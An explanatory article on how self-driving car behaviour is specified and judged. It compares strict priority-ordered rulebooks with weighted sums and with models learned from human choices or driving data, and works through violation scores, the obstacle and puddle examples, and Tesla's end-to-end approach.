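# Priority-ordered rulebooks and learned models for judging self-driving behaviour

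## Judging how a self-driving car behaves

A self-driving car uses software to steer, brake and accelerate for some or all of a journey. At any moment the software could send the car along many paths, so its makers need a statement of which paths count as better driving. Engineers call this a behaviour specification. Traffic law supplies much of it, but passengers also want comfort and progress, other road users expect some courtesy, and driving habits differ between cities. Helou, Dusi and colleagues noted in *The Reasonable Crowd* (2021) that developers had no consensus on how to balance these aims and no standard framework for writing the balance down.

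### Why a list of prohibitions falls short

The simplest specification would be a list of things the car must never do. This works as long as at least one available path respects every item on the list. *Rule-based Evaluation and Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (Xiao, Mehdipour and colleagues, 2021) describes a case where none does. A pedestrian walks into the car's lane, and the car cannot stay in that lane and above the minimum speed without hitting the pedestrian or another vehicle. Every option is therefore forbidden, and the list gives no way to choose among them. Most people would see that the car should slow down or, if the next lane is free, move over, but that judgement needs some notion of which breach is worse.

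*ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for testing driving software, describes two conflicts from real roads. In one, a scooter rider fell out of the bike lane in front of a Waymo car, which swerved left and nearly crossed into the oncoming lane. In the other, a Tesla entered the oncoming lane to avoid a large puddle, which spared its passengers some discomfort. Few people would object to the Waymo's swerve, but the Tesla's is more debatable, and a list of prohibitions alone cannot distinguish between them.

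Traffic law handles many such conflicts through exceptions, and programmers can do the same. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (Manas, Keser and Knoll, 2025), a survey of how engineers build law into driving software, describes a base rule against crossing a solid line, with an exception for passing a stalled vehicle with caution. But exceptions cover only the conflicts that somebody foresaw. Once an exception allows the car to cross the line, it also treats crossing by a tyre's width the same as crossing by a whole lane. Manas and colleagues conclude that classifying behaviour only as lawful or unlawful is too coarse, and that a car that has to break a rule should break it as little as it can.

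Helou and colleagues built 576 drives through 92 simulated traffic situations and checked each drive against 14 rules. The average drive broke four rules, and only about 4% broke none. These figures surely overstate how common breaches are in everyday traffic, because the researchers chose situations where rules conflict, did not intend the drives to represent safe behaviour, and used a lane-keeping rule that counts even legal lane changes as breaches. Still, a plain list of rules would reject about 96% of these drives without distinguishing among them.

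In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), who worked at the self-driving company nuTonomy, specify a car's behaviour by comparing outcomes with one another, including catastrophic ones. They class no outcome as impermissible, because a moving car has to do something, and when every option is terrible it should take the least terrible one.

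### Scenarios, trajectories, rules and violation scores

A *scenario* is a traffic situation with its map, the other road users and their movements. A *trajectory* is one way the car drives through a scenario over time. Censi and Helou both call this a "realization", since it includes the other road users' movements as well as the car's own path. The distinction matters little in Helou's simulations, where the other road users follow fixed courses whatever the car does. On a real road, their reactions to the car also affect the outcome.

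A *rule* pairs a desired behaviour with a measure of how badly a trajectory breaks it. The measure scores the whole trajectory with a single number, the *violation score*, which is zero when the trajectory obeys the rule and grows with the severity of the breach. Censi and colleagues write a rule as a function r from trajectories to the non-negative numbers, where r(x) < r(y) means that trajectory y breaks the rule more than x does.

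Three rules from the set that Helou and colleagues used will do for illustration. Chang and colleagues have since published a formula for each:

- **Correct side of the road.** The car breaks this rule by driving against the direction of traffic. At each time step the formula takes the area of the car's outline that lies on the wrong side, and it adds these areas up, so the score grows both with time and with how far the car strays.
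- **Clearance to a vehicle on the right.** The car breaks this rule by coming closer than some threshold distance D. If the smallest gap during the trajectory is d, the score is D − d, or zero if the gap never falls below D.
- **Speed limit.** The score is the square of the largest amount by which the car exceeds the limit.

A working specification has more rules than this. Chang and colleagues collected 19. In 2019 Censi and colleagues had about 15 in nuTonomy's production code. They estimated that covering all the rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including rare ones such as not scaring farm animals.

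### Why the score should grow with the breach

A rule could return 0 for obeyed and 1 for broken. Censi and colleagues use a speed limit of 45 km/h to show the problem with this yes/no score. They first replace it with the time the car spends above the limit, then multiply that time by the car's maximum excess speed. The table compares these scores for three invented drives, each of which exceeds the limit once, at a constant speed. Its last column applies the formula of Chang and colleagues.

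| Drive | Yes/no | Seconds above limit | Seconds × excess (km/h) | Peak excess squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 46 km/h for 40 seconds | 1 | 40 | 40 | 1 |
| 48 km/h for 10 seconds | 1 | 10 | 30 | 9 |
| 75 km/h for 3 seconds | 1 | 3 | 90 | 900 |

The yes/no score ties all three. Worse, it doesn't reward slowing down again. A car that exceeds the limit for a second, perhaps to avoid a collision, can stay over it for the rest of the scenario with no further penalty. Censi and colleagues assume that any rule may have to give way to a greater cause, so they want a score that keeps penalizing a breach for as long as it continues. They apply the same reasoning to collisions. They suggest scoring a collision with a person by the kinetic energy transferred to the body, so that braking improves the score even when the car can no longer avoid the impact.

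The graded scores also rank the cases differently. Scoring by time alone makes the burst at 75 km/h the mildest offence, though few people would call it that. Time multiplied by excess speed ranks 48 km/h for ten seconds as mildest, and the squared peak excess ranks the long drive at 46 km/h as mildest. Each formula reflects a different view of what makes speeding bad, and someone has to choose which to use.

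Other rules pose the same problem. For clearance, Chang and colleagues compared the worst single moment with the sum of all the shortfalls. The worst moment penalises one very close pass, while the sum penalises a car that is slightly too close all the way along. Switching between them changed the preferred trajectory in only 6 pairs in Helou's data. Requiring only the centre of the car, rather than its whole outline, to stay on the correct side of the road changed the preference in 69 pairs.

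Yes/no scoring is still used. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026) lists 25 rules with a threshold for each, and at any time step the car either breaks a rule or does not. With the published settings, the minimum distance to a pedestrian or cyclist is 0.625 metres, so gaps of 60 centimetres and 5 centimetres count the same at that step. *OVPD* (2026), a dataset from a Chinese driving-software competition, starts each car with ten points for rule compliance and deducts one per violation. Driving the wrong way therefore counts the same as stopping illegally, and an eleventh violation does not change the score. Such schemes are attractive because anyone can check the count against a log of events, but they discard much of the information that would be useful for ranking imperfect trajectories.

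Graded scores come in different units, square metres for one rule and squared speeds for another, so Xiao and colleagues scale each score to run from 0 to 1. For example, their rule on clearance to pedestrians requires a fixed distance plus an amount that rises with the car's speed. At each instant, they divide the shortfall by the gap required at the car's top speed and square the result. They keep the highest value for each pedestrian, average over the pedestrians and take the square root. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the car needs 2 metres at its present speed and 4 metres at top speed, and passes one pedestrian at 1 metre. The shortfall is 1 metre, so the score at that instant is (1/4)² = 0.0625. If that is the worst instant, the score for the whole trajectory is 0.25. Scaling makes the scores easier to read, but 0.25 on this rule is not necessarily as bad as 0.25 on the speed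 limit.

### Judging a trajectory and planning one

Judging means comparing existing trajectories or deciding whether one is good enough. A planner has to find a trajectory that the car can physically drive, using only what its sensors have picked up so far. Censi and colleagues separate the two tasks and treat the planner as a black box. *ScenicRules* covers only judging. It runs driving software in simulation, scores the result, and uses the scores to pick test conditions that are likely to expose further failures.

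The same model can nevertheless do both jobs, because a planner needs a criterion for its search and the judge's ranking can supply one. Sharing the ranking also avoids penalising software for behaving as designed, which will happen if it plans by one standard and is assessed by another. In a system built by Xiao and colleagues, the planner first tries to satisfy every rule. If it fails, it relaxes rules according to their priority, keeping the important ones as long as it can. The judge runs the same search after the event and fails a trajectory if it finds one that breaks the rules less. In one test, the trajectory being judged broke only the minimum speed rule, with a violation score of 0.682. It failed because the search found an alternative that also broke only that rule, with a score of 0.539.

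The paper acknowledges that this standard might fail too many trajectories, since even a slightly better alternative is enough to fail one, and suggests adding a "provisional pass". Hindsight makes the standard harsher still, because a car can do the best its sensors allow and still fail when the judge knows where everybody was going to be. In a comparable test, a planner that saw only 20 metres around the car scored 0.62 on the minimum speed rule, worse than the 0.44 scored by one with full knowledge of the scenario.

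Many planners also need a score that changes smoothly with the trajectory, because they improve the trajectory through small adjustments. A yes/no score is flat almost everywhere, so it doesn't indicate which way to adjust. *Learning to Explain While Planning* (2026) therefore uses penalties that stay near zero while the car obeys a rule and then rise roughly with the square of the breach, so doubling a substantial breach about quadruples its penalty.

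A judge that shares the planner's model can fail to notice that a rule is missing. In another of Xiao's tests, a parked car blocked the lane and a pedestrian had just stepped out of it. The planner's best trajectory was to stop behind the parked car, which broke only the minimum speed rule. Xiao and colleagues called this undesirable and proposed a further rule about reaching the destination. A judge with the same rules and priorities would have passed the trajectory, and people noticed the gap only by looking at the result.

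### From scores to a verdict

When each of two trajectories does worse on a different rule, deciding which is better requires a way to combine their violation scores.

A rulebook is a set of rules with priorities among them. Its simplest form is a strict priority order, or lexicographic order, which ranks the rules by importance and uses a lower rule to compare trajectories only when they tie on every higher one.

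A weighted sum multiplies each violation score by a weight and adds the results (w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + …), and the trajectory with the lower total ranks higher. The weights determine how large a reduction in one violation makes up for an increase in another.

A classifier trained on people's choices between pairs of trajectories takes a new pair and picks the trajectory that people would probably find more reasonable. The version that Helou and colleagues tested uses the differences between the two trajectories' violation scores, so experts still write the rules, but the data determine how much each rule matters.

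The weighted sum can be either a hand-written or a learned model, depending on whether an engineer sets the weights or an algorithm fits them to data.

In an invented scenario, a self-driving car is in the lane next to the centre line of a two-way road, and a slower vehicle on its right is driving close to the line between their lanes. In trajectory P, the car stays on its own side of the road and passes very close to the other vehicle. In trajectory Q, it moves left to leave room and crosses slightly onto the wrong side. The rule to stay on the correct side has the higher priority, and the two trajectories are alike in every other respect that matters.

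| Trajectory | Correct side of the road (higher priority) | Clearance on the right (lower priority) |
|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | 0.8 |
| Q | 0.05 | 0 |

Both P and Q would fail a list of prohibitions. Each score runs from 0 to 1 on its own rule's scale, so P's 0.8 means a gap that is much too small, and Q's 0.05 means a brief, shallow intrusion into the oncoming lane. Because the scales are separate, P's breach is not necessarily sixteen times as bad as Q's.

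## The case for a strict priority order of rules

Censi and colleagues at nuTonomy wanted a specification that lawmakers could begin and engineers could complete. The priorities in their rulebook form a pre-order, a ranking that allows ties and can leave some pairs unranked. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) gives an example of each of the three possible relations between two rules. Avoiding collisions has strict priority over using turn signals correctly. Staying within the drivable area and respecting the direction of the lane have equal rank. Protecting property and protecting animals are incomparable, meaning that neither ranks above the other and they are not ranked as equals.

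### From ranked rules to ranked trajectories

Trajectory x is at least as good as trajectory y if, for every rule r on which x does worse (r(x) > r(y)), x does better on some higher-priority rule r′ (r′(x) < r′(y)). If x is at least as good as y but not vice versa, x is strictly better. Two trajectories tie only if they have the same score on every rule, and they are incomparable if neither is at least as good as the other.

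This definition cannot produce a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Suppose A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, yet A does worse than C on some rule. Then on that rule, either A does worse than B or B does worse than C. In both cases, the definition requires a higher-ranked rule on which the first trajectory in that pair does better. If a loss in the other comparison cancels this gain, the definition requires a gain in that comparison on a still higher rule. Because the rulebook has finitely many rules, this process must end at a higher-ranked rule on which A does better than C, so A is at least as good as C overall. A planner choosing among a finite set of trajectories can therefore always find one that no other beats.

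If the rules form a single line from most to least important, the definition reduces to the lexicographic order. If x does better than y on the highest rule where they differ, every rule on which x does worse is lower, so this one advantage outweighs them all. Likewise, a dictionary puts "cabin" before "cable" because i comes before l, even though the last letter of "cabin" comes after the last letter of "cable".

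The two trajectories past the slow vehicle first differ on the rule about staying on the correct side of the road, where P scores 0 and Q scores 0.05. P therefore ranks higher, and its 0.8 on clearance is not considered. P would still rank higher if Q crossed the centre line by only a centimetre, because under a strict order better clearance cannot make up for a larger violation of the higher-priority rule.

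### Four ways past an obstacle

Censi and colleagues illustrate partial priorities with an obstacle in the car's lane and four possible trajectories. They use yes/no scores to keep the example simple.

| Trajectory | Blockage | Lane keeping | Clearance | Path length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a: the obstacle blocks the car | 1 | 0 | 1 | shortest |
| b: passes close by, inside the lane | 0 | 0 | 1 | second shortest |
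| c: crosses the lane boundary to leave room | 0 | 1 | 0 | third shortest |
| d: does the same over a longer path | 0 | 1 | 0 | longest |

Blockage has the highest priority and path length the lowest. Lane keeping and clearance lie between them and are incomparable with each other.

Trajectory a ranks below all the others because it alone breaks the top rule, and its short path cannot offset that. Trajectory c beats d because it is shorter and they tie on every other rule. Trajectories b and c are incomparable. b does worse on clearance and cannot offset this, because the only higher rule is blockage, on which they tie. Likewise, c does worse on lane keeping and has no advantage on a higher rule to offset it. Trajectories b and d are incomparable for the same reason.

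Adding a priority between lane keeping and clearance settles both pairs. If lane keeping ranks higher, the order from best to worst is b, c, d, a, and if clearance ranks higher, it is c, d, b, a. The team tried both versions in planning tests for nuTonomy's research car, a Renault Zoe, with a stationary vehicle to overtake. The planned path stayed in the lane but passed too close to the vehicle when lane keeping came first, and it crossed the lane boundary and left enough room when clearance came first.

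Censi and colleagues count the unranked pairs as an advantage, because a specification can leave open details that its author doesn't care about. Even with b and c unranked, the rulebook excludes a and d as best choices. The car still has to act, so nuTonomy's developers resolved the remaining ambiguities until they had a total order for the planner. Wongpiromsarn (2026) notes in *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* that any rulebook can be completed this way without contradicting its existing preferences, and that a best choice under the completed order is also a best choice under the original. Two manufacturers could therefore complete the same official rulebook differently, one choosing b and the other c, and both would comply with it.

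### Changing a rulebook without reversing its verdicts

Censi and colleagues allow three operations on a rulebook. Priority refinement adds a priority between two rules, as in the obstacle example. Aggregation merges rules of equal rank into one, and augmentation adds a rule below all the existing ones. By their theorem, each operation preserves every strict preference between trajectories, so if x was strictly better than y before the change, it remains so afterwards. But ties can be broken, because a new rule at the bottom can separate two trajectories that used to be equivalent.

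Aggregation, which merges equally ranked rules into one, matters most for the comparison with weighted sums. Before merging, two equally ranked rules with no rule above them can order x and y only if the rules don't contradict each other. In that case, x is at least as good as y if it scores no worse on both rules. The merged rule can use any formula that increases strictly with each score, including a weighted sum with positive weights. A rulebook therefore allows trade-offs only between rules of the same rank.

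If the rulebook for P and Q gave the two rules equal rank and merged them with a weight of 10 on staying on the correct side of the road and 1 on clearance, P would score 0.8 and Q would score 10 × 0.05 = 0.5, so Q would win. If the first weight were 20, Q would score 1 and P would win. Wongpiromsarn points out that ordinary weighted methods correspond to putting all the rules in one rank, and lexicographic methods to giving each rule its own rank. Most practical rulebooks would fall in between.

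One of nuTonomy's tests used such a mixture. The car had to move into the left lane before turning left at an intersection, but a stationary vehicle kept it from changing lanes far enough ahead. One rule penalised changing lanes close to the intersection, and another penalised turning away from the lane's normal course. The team combined these two rules into a weighted sum and gave blockage a higher priority than that sum. Changing the weight on turning changed the planned path, but no weight could have made a blocked path rank above a clear one.

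Some natural ways of merging rules fall outside the theorem. *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (Xiao, Mehdipour and colleagues, 2021) compares trajectories by their largest violation score among equally ranked rules. In its example, lane keeping and the speed limit share a rank, and a trajectory whose worse score is 0.35 beats one whose worse score is 0.4. This method is easy to explain, but it can erase a preference. Scores of 0.35 and 0.1 tie with 0.35 and 0.3, even though the first trajectory is better on one rule and no worse on the other.

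Adding a rule anywhere but at the bottom of the order is also risky, because it can change earlier verdicts. In a rulebook that ranks avoiding collisions above passenger comfort, the smoother of two collision-free trajectories wins. If we then insert a rule about the correct side of the road between those rules, and only the smoother trajectory breaks it, the other trajectory wins instead. Leaving the new rule incomparable with comfort doesn't avoid the problem, because the two trajectories then become incomparable, and merging the two rules later could favour either trajectory.

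Censi and colleagues propose an international rulebook with regional additions, such as which side of the road to drive on. Their theorem covers a block of local rules, provided that every one ranks below every international rule. This limits how easily a country can add its own rules. Driving on the proper side surely matters more than a smooth ride, so an international rulebook that already includes comfort has no suitable place for the driving-side rule. The plan works better if authors build from the top down, starting with human safety and adding comfort last.

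### What a strict order secures

With a weighted sum, small gains on minor rules can together outweigh a serious breach. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the rule against hitting pedestrians has a weight of 100 and one trajectory has a violation score of 0.01 on it, which adds 1 to its total penalty. Another trajectory doesn't break that rule, but its discomfort and delay add 1.1. The weighted sum then favours the trajectory that breaks the pedestrian rule. An engineer can raise the weight, but then has to check that no combination of lesser breaches, in any scenario, will exceed it. A strict order makes that check unnecessary, because no gain on lower-ranked rules can outweigh a breach of a higher-ranked one.

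Censi and colleagues apply the same reasoning to rules with learned parts. A car could learn from local traffic how much clearance drivers usually leave, while the rules protecting people stay above the clearance rule. They argue that the car could then adapt to local habits without compromising safety, even if someone tampered with the data. The ranking does provide this protection as long as the top rules cover every danger that matters and take none of their own thresholds from the data, but it doesn't help when a sensor misses a pedestrian.

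A strict order also gives an answer when every option is bad. In a simple example, a car is moving too fast to stop before an obstacle and can avoid hitting it only by crossing a double solid line. Avoiding a collision has priority over not crossing the line, so the car swerves. Censi and colleagues then add an oncoming vehicle in the other lane, so both options end in a collision. They split the collision rule in two and give avoiding collisions where the car is at fault priority over avoiding those that somebody else causes. Swerving would put the car at fault, so it stays in its lane.

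The team tested this by giving the planner false input in which two vehicles suddenly appeared about 12 metres away, one in each lane, both approaching at 1 metre per second. The car was travelling at 9.5 metres per second and could brake at no more than 3.5 metres per second squared, so it needed almost 13 metres to stop. The violation score was the car's expected speed at impact. When a single rule covered all collisions, the planner swerved into the oncoming lane, because the longer path left more room to brake and reduced the impact speed. When at-fault collisions had priority, the planner kept the car in its lane, even though the expected impact speed was higher there.

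Many people would object to this result because it puts avoiding blame ahead of reducing harm. Applied without exception, the same order would have the car accept a violent collision caused by someone else to avoid a slight one it caused itself. But the objection is only to the order of two rules, so reversing them or returning to a single collision rule would resolve it.

There is some evidence that people do consider who caused a breach. Chang and colleagues describe a scenario from Helou's data in which several pedestrians come close to the car. Their default order favoured a lane change to restore the clearance, but most of the people judging the trajectories wanted the car to hold its course. Chang and colleagues attribute this to the pedestrians having caused the problem, and suggest distinguishing breaches by the car from breaches by others. This case involved clearance, however, so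 it doesn't show that people would accept a harder impact to avoid blame.

Censi and colleagues considered only human safety's place at the top to be fixed. They thought national or global regulations, rather than engineers, should set the priorities on safety and liability after an informed public debate, and manufacturers could then decide the rest. A strict order suits such a debate because people can argue about whether one rule should come before another without agreeing on numerical weights.

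A regulator would also have to specify the formula for each rule's violation score, because a different formula can change the verdict even if the priorities stay the same.

### Writing the order by hand

One objection is that people cannot write these orders by hand. The 14 rules that Helou and colleagues used form 91 pairs, and the 19 in *ScenicRules* form 171. Chang and colleagues count more than 10³⁵ possible orders for 19 rules, including orders that leave some pairs unranked. There are 19 factorial, or about 1.2 × 10¹⁷, strict orders from first to last.

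A rulebook designer doesn't have to search through all of these orders, because priorities are transitive and deciding one pair often settles others. The designer can add rules to the list one at a time, comparing each new rule with the middle of the list, then with the middle of the remaining half, and so on. This orders 14 rules in at most 41 comparisons and 19 rules in at most 64. Giving a reason for each choice is harder, and Chang and colleagues say that most of the possible orders are hard to interpret or justify.

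They reply by sorting their 19 rules into seven groups and ranking the groups instead of the individual rules. Every rule in a higher group takes precedence over every rule in a lower one. The table shows their default order.

| Group, from highest to lowest priority | Purpose of its rules |
|---|---|
| Safety-critical | Directly protect road users |
| Road compliance | Keep the car where the road's layout allows |
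| Safety-enhancing | Make traffic safer and smoother, even where a breach poses no immediate danger |
| Social interpretability | Make the car predictable to others |
| Precautionary measures | Reduce foreseeable future risks |
| Progress and passenger comfort (two groups) | Reach the destination and give a smooth ride |

Seven groups form only 21 pairs. Grouping eliminates more pairs in a larger rulebook. The roughly 200 rules in Censi's estimate form 19,900 pairs, but the dozen groups in the same proposal form only 66. Within a group, whoever writes the rulebook can apply a general principle, such as giving all the rules equal rank or putting those about vulnerable road users first. In the default order, staying on the correct side of the road is a road-compliance rule and clearance is a safety-enhancing rule, so P would rank above Q here too.

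Grouping makes the order less flexible, since an author cannot raise one rule above another group without moving it out of its own. Chang and colleagues also accept that no single order suits every situation. An ambulance on duty might rank progress above road compliance and drive against the traffic. Predictability might rank higher at a busy intersection, where hesitation confuses other drivers. A car with weakened brakes should give more priority to keeping its distance. These exceptions are sensible, but each changes which rules the car may break to satisfy others. The specification therefore needs to define when each order applies, and the software has to recognise those situations correctly.

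An author who is unsure of the order can also use data to adjust it. Chang and colleagues start from a hand-written order and repeatedly make the swap between two groups of rules that most improves agreement with human choices, until no swap helps. A more conservative version swaps only neighbouring groups, which preserves most of the original order.

### Rulebooks since 2019

In 2019 Censi and colleagues wrote that nuTonomy's cars worked in this way, but warned that their description might not apply to the company's later products. Collin, Bilka and colleagues used rulebooks in 2020 to identify unsafe scenarios. Xiao and colleagues, at Boston University and the self-driving company Motional, built their planner and judge on rulebooks. They required that, for any two rules, either one outranks the other or both rank equally, because the planner relaxes the ranks in a set sequence. With three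 ranks, the planner makes at most eight attempts, one for each combination of ranks it could relax. Each further rank doubles the maximum, so twelve ranks would allow 4,096 attempts, which is another practical reason to keep the number of ranks small.

A 2025 survey by Manas and colleagues presents rulebooks as a structured way to choose the lesser evil when traffic rules conflict. Work in 2026 includes the *ScenicRules* benchmark and two planning papers, *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* and *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*. The second planning paper expresses its rules in signal temporal logic, a formal language for describing how quantities change over time. However, much of the research comes from a small group of researchers. Wongpiromsarn and Emilio Frazzoli both helped introduce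 rulebooks; Wongpiromsarn also worked on *The Reasonable Crowd* and *ScenicRules*, and Frazzoli worked with Xiao. These papers therefore show continuing interest more than independent adoption by the industry.

Wongpiromsarn's two papers from 2026 address a problem with strict orders when a car plans under uncertainty. Almost every trajectory carries some small chance of a collision, and two trajectories are unlikely to have exactly the same chance. A strict order would then decide nearly every case on the top rule and rarely reach the lower ones. Wongpiromsarn gives each rule a measure of risk and a threshold. All trajectories at or below the threshold tie on that rule, and the next rule decides between them. The later paper turns this into a planning method and tests it on a simulated highway merge.

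The earlier paper considers a car travelling at 15 metres per second and approaching pedestrians on the pavement 25 metres ahead. One of them may step into the road, and some are more likely to do so if the car slows down, because they think it is giving way. Avoiding pedestrians ranks first and lane keeping second. Helping the flow of traffic and passenger comfort come next, with no order between them.

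| The car's action | Chance of hitting a pedestrian | Squared speed at impact | Lower-ranked breaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps its speed and lane | 0.1% | 225 | None |
| Brakes gently | 1% | 175 | Slows traffic a little |
| Brakes hard and stops | 0 | No impact | Slows traffic, uncomfortable |
| Keeps its speed, moves 1 metre out of its lane | 0 | No impact | Lane keeping |

Gentle braking makes a collision less severe but ten times as likely. If the designer accepts a 0.1% chance of collision, the best choice is to keep the same speed and lane. If not, the car should move over if the lane-keeping threshold allows a deviation of 1 metre, and stop otherwise. Gentle braking is best if the designer considers only the worst possible outcome and sets the threshold for squared impact speed at 175 or more but below 225. The priority order is the same in all these cases, so a regulator who fixed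 only the order would let whoever set the thresholds choose between driving on and stopping.

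## The case for learning the judgement from data

People have to decide every priority, threshold and formula in a rulebook. With a learned model, some of those decisions come from examples of people driving, or of people choosing between two drives. An algorithm adjusts the model until its judgements match the examples as closely as possible.

Learned models differ mainly in their input. A classifier can use the violation scores of hand-written rules. A reward function, which gives better driving a higher number, can use hand-written features of a trajectory or a description of it produced by a neural network. An end-to-end network turns camera images into steering and acceleration with no list of rules in between.

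### Classifiers that compare violation scores

Helou and colleagues trained several classifiers on human choices. They showed 65 experienced drivers pairs of videos in which the car handled the same scenario differently, and asked which drive was more reasonable. Several people judged each of the 1,682 pairs. The researchers combined the answers into a score for each trajectory and labelled the higher-scoring one in each pair as more reasonable.

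The classifiers take as input the first trajectory's violation scores minus the second's. For P and Q, the two trajectories past the slow vehicle, the difference is 0 − 0.05 = −0.05 for the rule on keeping to the correct side of the road and 0.8 − 0 = 0.8 for the clearance rule. P does slightly better on the side rule and much worse on clearance.

Logistic regression multiplies each difference by a weight, adds the results and converts the total into a probability. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the weights are 6 for the side rule and 3 for clearance. The sum is easier to follow as a separate cost for each trajectory:

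- P costs 6 × 0 + 3 × 0.8 = 2.4.
- Q costs 6 × 0.05 + 3 × 0 = 0.3.

P costs 2.1 more than Q. The model therefore puts the probability that people prefer Q at 1/(1 + e^(−2.1)), or about 0.89.

The exchange rate is the ratio of the two weights. One unit of violation on the side rule counts as much as two units on clearance, so Q's 0.05 on the side rule is equivalent to only 0.1 on clearance, and Q reduces the clearance violation by 0.8. The table shows what happens if Q crosses further into the oncoming lane while P stays the same.

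| Q's score on the side rule | Q's cost | Probability that people prefer Q |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.89 |
| 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.77 |
| 0.4 | 2.4 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 4.8 | 0.08 |

A strict order with the side rule on top would choose P in every row. Doubling both weights would keep the exchange rate the same, so the tie would still come at 0.4, but the probability in the first row would rise to 0.985. The ratio of the weights determines which trajectory the model ranks higher, and their size determines how confident it is.

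The algorithm starts with a guess at the weights. For each labelled pair, it computes a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the trajectory people preferred. With weights of 6 and 3, the penalty is 0.12 if people preferred Q and 2.22 if they preferred P. The algorithm then adjusts the weights to lower the total penalty over all the pairs. Helou and colleagues also penalised large weights, which helps to keep a model from fitting chance patterns in a small dataset.

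A decision tree sorts pairs of trajectories by a series of yes/no questions. For example, the first question might be whether P's clearance score is more than 0.5 worse than Q's. It is, so the next question is whether Q's score on the side rule is more than 0.3 worse than P's. It isn't. In training pairs with the same two answers, people mostly chose the trajectory with more clearance, so the tree picks Q.

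The algorithm builds the tree from the top down. At each step it picks the question that best separates the pairs in which people preferred the first trajectory from those in which they preferred the second. Helou and colleagues measured the separation with Gini impurity, which is 0.5 for a group that splits evenly, 0.18 for one that splits 90 to 10 and 0 for a unanimous one. Logistic regression trades off any two rules at a fixed rate, whereas a tree can make clearance matter more or less depending on the results for other rules.

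A random forest is a collection of decision trees that decides by majority vote. Each tree usually learns from a different random sample of the data, so the trees' individual mistakes partly cancel out.

Learning from data doesn't guarantee that a model can weigh how badly each rule is broken. Helou's team also trained a Bayesian network, a model of how probabilities depend on one another. Its only input was which trajectory broke each rule more. It would therefore give the same result for P and Q whether Q crossed the centre line by a centimetre or by a whole lane.

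The other classifiers receive the size of each difference but not its starting value. They therefore treat a change from 0 to 0.05 on the side rule the same as a change from 0.8 to 0.85, though many people would mind the first centimetres over the line less than the last ones before an oncoming car. Helou and colleagues say they chose this input for simplicity.

### Rewards inferred from driving or from choices

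Recorded driving also contains information about what people prefer. Inverse reinforcement learning fits a reward function under which the trajectories drivers took score better than the alternatives they did not take.

Suppose the reward is the negative of a weighted sum of violations, and a driver in our scenario takes Q. For Q to have a higher reward than P, the side weight times 0.05 must be less than the clearance weight times 0.8, so the side weight must be less than 16 times the clearance weight. If the same driver elsewhere refuses to cross by 0.4 to gain the same clearance, the side weight must be more than twice the clearance weight. These two observations put the ratio of the side weight to the clearance weight between 2 and 16, and more would narrow the range. Real drivers are inconsistent, so practical methods usually look for a reward that makes the recorded driving probable,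 without requiring it to explain every choice.

Researchers can infer a reward from pairwise choices in much the same way. Helou and colleagues compare recorded driving and simulation as sources of data, and recommend using both. Recorded driving is more realistic, but rare or dangerous situations are hard to collect. Simulation lets researchers build any comparison they need, but people find it difficult to judge comfort and speed from a simulated drive.

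A reward can also come from a neural network, a model with a very large number of adjustable weights. In *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2024) describe a planner that works this way, from Motional, the company behind much of the rulebook research. One part of the network proposes several trajectories. Another gives each a reward for how closely it resembles what a human would do, and the car follows the one with the highest reward. The developers trained it on 80 hours of expert driving. In simulation it was competitive with the top entries in a public planning challenge, though slightly weak at starting from a stop.

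### Networks that drive from camera images

Motional's planner relies on separate software to identify other road users. Tesla's driving software, Full Self-Driving (FSD), no longer has that division. It is a single network that takes in video from up to eight cameras, along with the car's speed and route. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI team, described the technology in *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future* (2025), a recorded conference talk. He estimated that 30 seconds of input amounts to about two billion tokens, the small units into which the input is divided. The network outputs two numbers, one for steering and one for acceleration.

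Such a network only steers the car, so its judgement of trajectories P and Q is implicit in where the car goes. To judge a trajectory with it, somebody would have to compare that trajectory with the one the network would have driven. This measures similarity to the network's driving, not the severity of any particular breach.

### Trade-offs and context

The best argument for learned models is that people accept a small breach of an important rule to avoid a large breach of a lesser one. One of Helou's pairs closely resembles P and Q, and all 14 people who judged it preferred the trajectory that crossed slightly onto the wrong side. A model with weights can reproduce that choice and still reject a trajectory that goes far into the oncoming lane.

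Which trajectory is better also depends on context. In another of Helou's pairs, the car came too close to pedestrians on the road in both trajectories. The hand-written rule scored the slower trajectory worse, but 33 of 34 people preferred it. The researchers suggest this was because the car was going much faster in the other. The rule already required more distance at higher speeds, but evidently the increase was too small. An expert could correct the formula, but it took data to reveal the mistake.

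Elluswamy makes a broader version of this argument in the 2025 talk, saying that Tesla moved away from separate, hand-designed modules partly because human values are hard to write in code. For example, a car approaching an obstacle can brake early, which wastes time, or keep its speed and brake later, which is uncomfortable. The right balance between time and comfort is different at low and high speeds.

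His main example, like one in *ScenicRules*, is a car that can only avoid a large puddle by entering the oncoming lane. Someone writing the decision by hand would have to put numbers on the unpleasantness of the puddle and the risk of the oncoming lane. In the video he shows, the road ahead is clearly visible and empty, and he thinks the car should obviously go around the puddle.

Elluswamy returned to the puddle in *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla* (2026). Suppose a programmer has a rule against entering the oncoming lane and adds one about avoiding puddles. The rules conflict when avoiding a puddle means entering that lane. He calls this a "tiny trolley problem", after the thought experiment about choosing whom a runaway tram will hit. The right choice depends on whether a car is coming, and the software may not detect one if something is blocking its view. He concludes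 that the software has to take the whole scene into account at once.

Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving* quotes a post in which Elluswamy argues that the judgement should come from human data. When Tesla trains on this data, he writes, "the robots learn values that are aligned with what humans value".

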